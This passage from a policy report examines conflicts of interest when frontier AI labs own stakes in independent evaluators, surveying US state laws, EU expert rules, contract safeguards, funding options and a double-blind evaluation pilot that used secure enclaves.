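The proposal's equity limits apply to auditors who own part of a lab. A lab's purchase of shares in an audit firm would fall under two broader provisions, that auditors should disclose any financial or advisory tie and that they should be free from commercial influence. A strict accreditor could reject any firm with a lab as a shareholder under the second provision, while another might accept a 0.4 per cent stake if it were disclosed. The rules of financial auditing, one of the proposal's main models, explicitly ban such stakes.

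### Laws in the American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate large AI developers, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 does require developers to report how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer can do this without disclosing that it owns part of an evaluator.

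Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the duty begins. The law also sets detailed requirements for screening auditors for conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

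The law is less clear about a lab's stake in its auditor. The software reseller Carahsoft summarises the requirement as banning auditors that have a financial interest in the developer. On its face, that would disqualify an auditor that owns Anthropic shares but not one that Anthropic partly owns. Kalkar and colleagues describe a broader requirement that auditors be "financially independent" of frontier companies. An auditor that relied on a lab for its next funding round could fail that test, though a lab with a tiny stake might argue that the auditor did not depend on it.

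Subcontracting could create another gap. An accounting firm with no ties to Anthropic might take on the Illinois audit and hire Goodfire to examine Claude's internals. If the screening covered only the accounting firm, much of the technical evidence could still come from a company Anthropic partly owns. AI testing firms are small and specialised, so large auditors will probably need their help.

Other states are experimenting with independent verification organisations, expert bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets an organisation qualify by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers do not have to hire one. A separate law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

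Connecticut created a pilot for up to five verification organisations in May 2026. A company that passes verification can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, so a lenient assessment could help it in court as well as with customers. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether such organisations would be useful.

California's law deserves the most attention on ownership because the state's Government Operations Agency must decide which applicants are independent. If the agency adopted the auditor rule, Goodfire could not qualify to assess Anthropic while Anthropic remained a shareholder. If it adopted the control test from AEF-1, Goodfire probably could. The agency might also approve Goodfire for some labs and not others, since a tie to Anthropic creates different problems when Goodfire assesses an OpenAI model.

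Kalkar and colleagues also list proposals that have not become law. An Ohio bill would license only organisations independent of the AI industry, and would let the state revoke the licence if they lost that independence. Read literally, this is broader than independence from the client, and could exclude any firm in which a frontier lab owns a stake. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

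### Europe's rules for official experts

The EU's Code of Practice makes an allowance for labs that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator. A strict ban on labs owning shares in evaluators could therefore shrink the pool of eligible evaluators and make it easier for a lab to justify having no outside test.

The European Commission can also evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to help. In March 2026 it published draft rules for choosing them. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) describes criteria that include shared ownership, governance, staff and contracts between an expert and an AI provider over the previous 12 months. "Shared ownership" could cover a lab that holds shares in a testing firm, and perhaps a venture firm that holds shares in both.

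But the draft only required the Commission to take these ties into account. It set no percentage at which an expert had to withdraw and did not require experts to declare their conflicts. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce AI risks, compared this with the stricter rules at other European agencies. The European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare financial investments and other interests from the previous five years. The European Medicines Agency excludes people who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years.

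Uuk proposed that experts have no current ties to any provider of general-purpose AI models, not just the one under evaluation. If that included shareholdings, Anthropic's stake would keep Goodfire from helping the Commission test either Claude or OpenAI's models. Past ties would not disqualify anyone until August 2028, because few people from outside the labs have the necessary skills. After that, a conflict with any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. He also wanted the Commission to remove experts who lost their independence or hid a serious conflict.

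The final regulation took effect on 10 August 2026 and covers the selection and appointment of independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). It governs experts who work for the Commission, so it does not cover a testing firm that a lab hires for its own purposes. Uuk criticised the draft criteria, which may have changed before adoption.

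### Guidance on how to test

Governments and labs have also published advice for evaluators, mostly about methods. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued guidance on automated evaluations, which score a model's answers by repeatable methods without direct human judgement. The network brings together Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The guidance's intended readers include third-party evaluators, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

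The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes its members' practices for outside assessments and recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves much to the labs' discretion. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance covers how to design valid tests for models that use tools and keep track of information over many steps.

An evaluator with a conflict of interest has less freedom to overlook a bad result if it has to publish its scoring rules and record every test it ran. But guidance on methods still lets a lab-backed startup choose which risks it tests for.

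The table compares the main rules and proposals by the direction of ownership they cover.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Ownership covered | Threshold | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 2-01, auditors | Binding | Both directions | Any direct stake by the client; over 5% for its officers and directors; any direct stake by the auditor in the client | Does not remove the ban |
| EU Regulation 1060/2009, rating agencies | Binding | Both directions, and investors that own part of both companies | No new rating at 10% for rated companies and shared investors | From 5% |
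| SEC Rule 17g-5, rating agencies | Binding | Both directions, but only control when the rated company is the owner | Any direct stake by the agency or responsible analyst in the rated company; control in the other direction | Other material conflicts |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary | Both directions | Control by the company under evaluation; any direct equity held by individual evaluators or their immediate families | Potential conflicts, including a competitor's stake |
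| Brundage and colleagues | Proposal | Equity limits for auditors who own part of a lab | Any direct stake for lead auditors | Other team members' equity and any financial tie |
| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Proposal | Commercial ties in general | "Significant" ties | Relevant conflicts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits from 2028 | An auditor's interest in the lab; the reverse is unclear | Any financial interest, according to Carahsoft | Conflict screening; audit report published |
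| California SB 53 | Binding | No ownership limit | None | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| California SB 813 | Optional state approval | Independence in general | For the state agency to interpret | Documented methods |
| EU draft criteria for Commission experts, March 2026 | Draft of a binding regulation | Shared ownership | None; ties only taken into account | No duty to declare conflicts, according to Uuk |

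## How could a startup take a lab's money and still test its models credibly?

A startup can remove most of a lab's formal power as a shareholder by negotiating the right terms before it sells the shares. Those terms do much less to curb the startup's own wish to please a rich backer, so it also needs rules about whose models it tests and how it reports the results. Some evaluators refuse investment from labs altogether.

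### Terms to write into the share sale

Anthropic has itself taken money from much larger companies without giving them votes. Its Class N shares carry the same economic rights as its ordinary Class A shares but no votes, except where the law requires them. Anthropic says the holders are mainly strategic business partners. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, and together they were projected to own about 28.4 per cent of the company after its stock market listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

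A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A safety startup should change this rule before adopting it. If Anthropic held such shares in a startup and sold them to OpenAI, OpenAI would get votes that Anthropic never had. The startup could prevent this by making the shares non-voting whenever a frontier lab holds them.

The table compares non-voting shares with other terms a startup could ask for.

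| Contract term | What it closes | What it leaves open | Main cost | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Votes on directors, a sale or new shares | Contractual vetoes, information, hopes of more money | The lab may pay less or decline | Anthropic's Class N shares; Meta's stake in Scale AI |
| Waived information rights | Accounts, budgets and inspection of the books | Anything the founders choose to tell the lab | The lab cannot check on its investment | NVCA's template gives up the legal right to inspect |
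| No board observer | Board papers and discussions | Directors from venture firms that own lab shares | The board loses an expert's advice | Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI |
| Cap on any one lab's holding | Growth towards control | The lab's power as a customer | Less money from that lab | Similar thresholds in EU rules for rating agencies |
| Equal stakes for several labs | One lab's advantage over its rivals as a shareholder | Interests that all the labs share | Conflicts with more labs | No known case among safety startups |

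A cap works only if it counts every stake connected to the lab. Otherwise OpenAI could hold 2 per cent of a startup itself while its Startup Fund held another 5 per cent and its executives held more. A cap need not limit the startup's fundraising much. In a $50 million round that values the company at $250 million, a lab under a 2 per cent cap could still invest $5 million, a tenth of the round.

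Giving several labs equal stakes solves only part of the problem. Suppose three labs each own 3 per cent of a startup. If one wants a softer report on its model, the other two have no reason to help and may prefer a harsh one. But all three might object to research showing that a training method they all use makes models deceptive. The startup would also have three conflicts to disclose instead of one, and a rule as strict as the one for financial auditors would bar it from testing any of the three labs' models.

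None of these terms stops founders from hoping that a lab will one day buy their company. A standstill clause, in which an investor promises not to bid for the company for a set period, would weaken that hope. Founders might find it the most expensive term, since it could cost them a sale like the $5 billion one OpenAI explored with Goodfire. However, the clause would bind only labs that already own shares, and OpenAI was not a known shareholder of Goodfire.

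Even good terms reassure outsiders only if the startup publishes them.

### Refusing the test or refusing the money

The surest safeguard is for a startup never to test its investor's models, because the lab then has no report to influence. Goodfire could keep Anthropic as a shareholder and continue its work at OpenAI, as long as it left the testing of Claude to others. Readers might still worry that Goodfire would be too harsh on its investor's rivals. The rule also harms the public by removing a qualified tester of the investor's models. There are few such testers, and a lab is likely to invest in one of the better ones.

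Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, rules out investments and miscellaneous grants from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Labs may still pay Apollo for evaluations, generally at a market price, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

Two months after publishing those norms, Apollo announced that it was becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) named ten investors in its seed round, none of them a frontier lab, and said that investors had offered more money than it needed. Refusing labs' investments evidently did not stop it from raising funds. But the policy does not cover investors with their own ties to labs. Fifty Years, the venture firm that led the round, had invested alongside OpenAI in Red Queen Bio.

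Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations. The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, Apollo will reserve a second seat, so mission directors would still have a third of the votes, enough to raise objections but not to overrule the other directors. Such a seat would be useful at Goodfire, where one director comes from a venture firm with a large stake in Anthropic, a conflict that would remain even if Anthropic waived its own rights.

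Apollo is also building a separate business that sells software for monitoring AI agents, and it wants frontier developers among its customers. A lab whose models Apollo evaluates could then also be a valuable software customer, a conflict that Apollo's ban on lab investment does not prevent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict when it audited the energy company Enron. Tech Policy Press recounts that the firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud.

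METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, has a stricter funding policy. It says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs. It does accept a significant amount of free use of the labs' models, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and its costs would rise if a lab withdrew that access.

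Refusing payment from labs makes hiring harder. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that METR has to compete with the labs for people who understand the latest safety research.

It also leaves METR dependent on the labs for access. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the project's design. For example, it offered participating companies a "silent exit option", presumably a way to withdraw without publicity. METR did limit the companies' power over the text. It sent them a draft a week before publication, for notice, not approval, and made only minor edits in response.

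### Separation, disclosure and a second tester

A startup that tests its investor's models can at least recuse scientists who own shares in the lab. Recusal is enough when only one scientist has a conflict and a colleague can take over, but it cannot resolve a conflict shared by the whole company.

A separate evaluation unit goes further by keeping the startup's own managers and salespeople from seeing or shaping the results. METR has similar internal barriers, though it built them to protect labs' secrets. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers evaluating a model can see its answers. Colleagues know an unreleased model by a codename, such as "playful-panda", and each evaluation has its own restricted copy of the software.

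A startup could use the same methods to keep draft findings from its directors and investors. But the unit's staff would still work for a company that the lab partly owned, and the chief executive would still set their budget. A firm with 20 employees may also struggle to staff two separate teams. The barrier would be more convincing if the unit had a guaranteed budget and could publish without the chief executive's approval.

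Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. SecureBio's policy is to state in every public report whether it received funding, and to disclose other conflicts that bear on the assessment. It asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others. SecureBio also controls the analysis in its public reports. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results, and SecureBio tells readers if a removal materially affects its conclusions.

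When disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the AI company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. If Red Queen Bio had done the same for its GPT-5 experiment, it could have disclosed OpenAI's investment and chosen its own headline finding.

Disclosure does not reduce the lab's influence, and readers may not know how far to discount a result. A second tester with no tie to the lab can give them another result to compare it with, and need not repeat every assessment. In the earlier invented example, a chance of exposure above 7.5 per cent was enough to deter a startup from softening a report. Suppose the second tester repeats one assessment in five, chosen at random afterwards, and catches half of the softened results it checks. The chance of exposure is then 20% × 50%, or 10 per cent. Repeating only one in ten lowers the chance to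 5 per cent, which is too low to deter the startup.

Having a second tester repeat a fifth of the startup's assessments would add roughly a fifth to the cost of testing. The lab would have to give the second tester equally good access. The second tester would also have to choose some of its own questions, because repeating the startup's questions would not reveal any that the startup had avoided.

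### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

Evaluators that use a lab's own interface have to send it their test questions. SecureBio limits the damage by keeping some tasks private and checking whether models do worse on them than on the rest. It also reports only overall scores, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model for particular tasks. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google had relied on contracts and promises not to log test prompts.

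In 2026 Google tried a technical solution with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, and AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute led by Miles Brundage. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on unpublished prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts came from the industry consortium MLCommons and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

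The tests took place inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each processor, and the processor uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip, and any change to the software would change the fingerprint.

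Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe seven steps:

1. The model's owner and the tester agree to work together, and each prepares its material.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for the signed fingerprint and compare it with the one they expect.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions to practise on.
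5. The owner uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the tester uploads the prompts and any scoring code. Either can hide parts of its code.
6. Each reviews the code that the other has left visible and decides whether to approve the test.
7. Once both have approved, the test runs, and the result goes to whichever party they chose beforehand.

Step 6 is difficult because each party has to approve code it cannot fully read. Hidden code could copy the prompts and send them to the owner. To prevent this, hidden code can use only a list of basic operations, such as adding two sets of numbers, that cannot send anything out of the enclave. Software checks that the code uses only these operations and reports the result to the other party. The tester can then know, without learning how the model works, that the hidden code cannot leak the prompts.

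The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini depended on some of Google's proprietary code, and the engineers decided replacing that code would take too much work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved operations, and it knowingly accepted this arrangement.

AVERI also could not reproduce the fingerprint of the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it from its public source code, because the build used private keys. Google's service signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. Here Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, so AVERI had to put some trust in the company it was hiding the prompts from.

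Using another company's cloud would help, but a neutral one may be hard to find. Amazon and Google are major cloud providers and large shareholders in Anthropic, so neither would be an ideal host for a test of Claude. The pilot's technical write-up was not independent either. Half of its 30 authors list a Google affiliation, and the first author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined. Google was one of OpenMined's early funders, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

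The pilot was still a large advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of public data. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5 per cent and say that legal agreements and code review took more effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one chip, but the largest models would need many linked enclaves.

If Goodfire tested Claude this way, Anthropic could not read the prompts as they passed through its servers, but as a shareholder it would still have the same power over what Goodfire tested and published. In the pilot, AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score for Gemini, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

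### Money from other sources

A startup with enough money from elsewhere can refuse a lab's investment or afford to lose the lab as a customer. One proposal would pool the labs' money so that no lab pays its own tester. In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie suggested that each large AI company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at 2025 levels was between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with the same lab for too long.

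Ten million dollars would buy at most ten of the level 2 audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. The fund would stop labs from rewarding lenient testers with more work, but a lab could still own shares in an assessor the fund chose, so the fund would need its own ownership rule. Koivula and Tlaie also wanted the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the labs, to provide the first money. Voluntary contributors could threaten to leave, a threat that a compulsory levy would remove. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors.

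Governments already fund some of this work. METR has a small contract with the European AI Office to advise on measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and it also receives funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. With public money, a tester doesn't have to please a lab to get funding, but budgets change with governments, and the tester may still need a lab's permission to examine an unreleased model.

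Insurers would have reason to want accurate reports, because they would pay for the harm that a lenient one missed. They could charge less to labs that passed a credible assessment. Koivula and Tlaie concede that such insurance is difficult when one failure could cause losses around the world at once, and they argue that it would require clear laws on who is liable.

Philanthropy has filled much of the funding gap so far. OpenMined says a multi-year commitment from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving allowed it to take its enclave work from early prototypes to the pilot. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

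Donations can also tie an evaluator to a lab. Anthropic employees supplied 32 per cent of Transluce's 2025 revenue from their personal holdings. If such donors cut their gifts in proportion to a fall in Anthropic's share price, a 10 per cent fall would cost Transluce 3.2 per cent of its revenue. A harsh report that lowered the share price could therefore reduce Transluce's income even if no donor objected to the report.

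METR refuses donations from lab employees, but its rule, as worded, does not cover former employees or outside investors who hold lab shares. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research, but accepts free model use from six companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lab employees who are free to sell their shares can weaken their financial tie to the lab by selling before they donate. A donor who has sold all their shares no longer loses money when an evaluator criticises the company, but may still feel loyal to it.

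### One startup, three sizes of stake

Suppose a lab owns part of a startup that wants to test the lab's models. A strict rule, like the one for financial auditors, forbids the test if the lab directly owns any shares. A disclosure rule, like AEF-1, allows the test if the startup discloses the stake and the lab does not control the startup.

| Lab's stake | Value | Enough for the disclosure rule | Enough for the strict rule |
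|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $1 million | A statement beside every result, if the lab has no special veto | Buy the shares back first, or leave the lab's models to others |
| 10% | $25 million | The same statement, plus published terms showing that the lab has no vetoes or other means of control | The same choice, but few young firms could afford the shares |
| 49% | $122.5 million | Disclosure, non-voting shares and a board free of the lab's people, though an assessor might still find control | In practice, leave the lab's models to others |

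If a lab holds 0.4 per cent of a startup, the startup should buy the shares back if it expects to test the lab's models often. When it sells the shares, it could secure the right to buy them back at a price set by a formula, so that the lab cannot demand more. The startup would lose a famous shareholder but would no longer have to explain the stake in every report.

A 10 per cent stake calls for more safeguards than the minimum under either rule. Non-voting shares, waived information rights and a standstill clause would limit what the lab could do, and a second tester could check some of the results. These measures would satisfy the disclosure rule, but not the strict rule or a rule with the EU's 10 per cent threshold for rating agencies.

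A rule that required disclosure but did not ban control would accept the same one-sentence statement whether a lab owned 0.4 or 49 per cent of the startup. Readers would be right to want more at 49 per cent. Even with non-voting shares and an independent board, the startup would know that its largest owner could refuse to support the next funding round, and rival labs might stop sending it unreleased models. It could still sell its tools to the lab, but someone else should test that lab's models.
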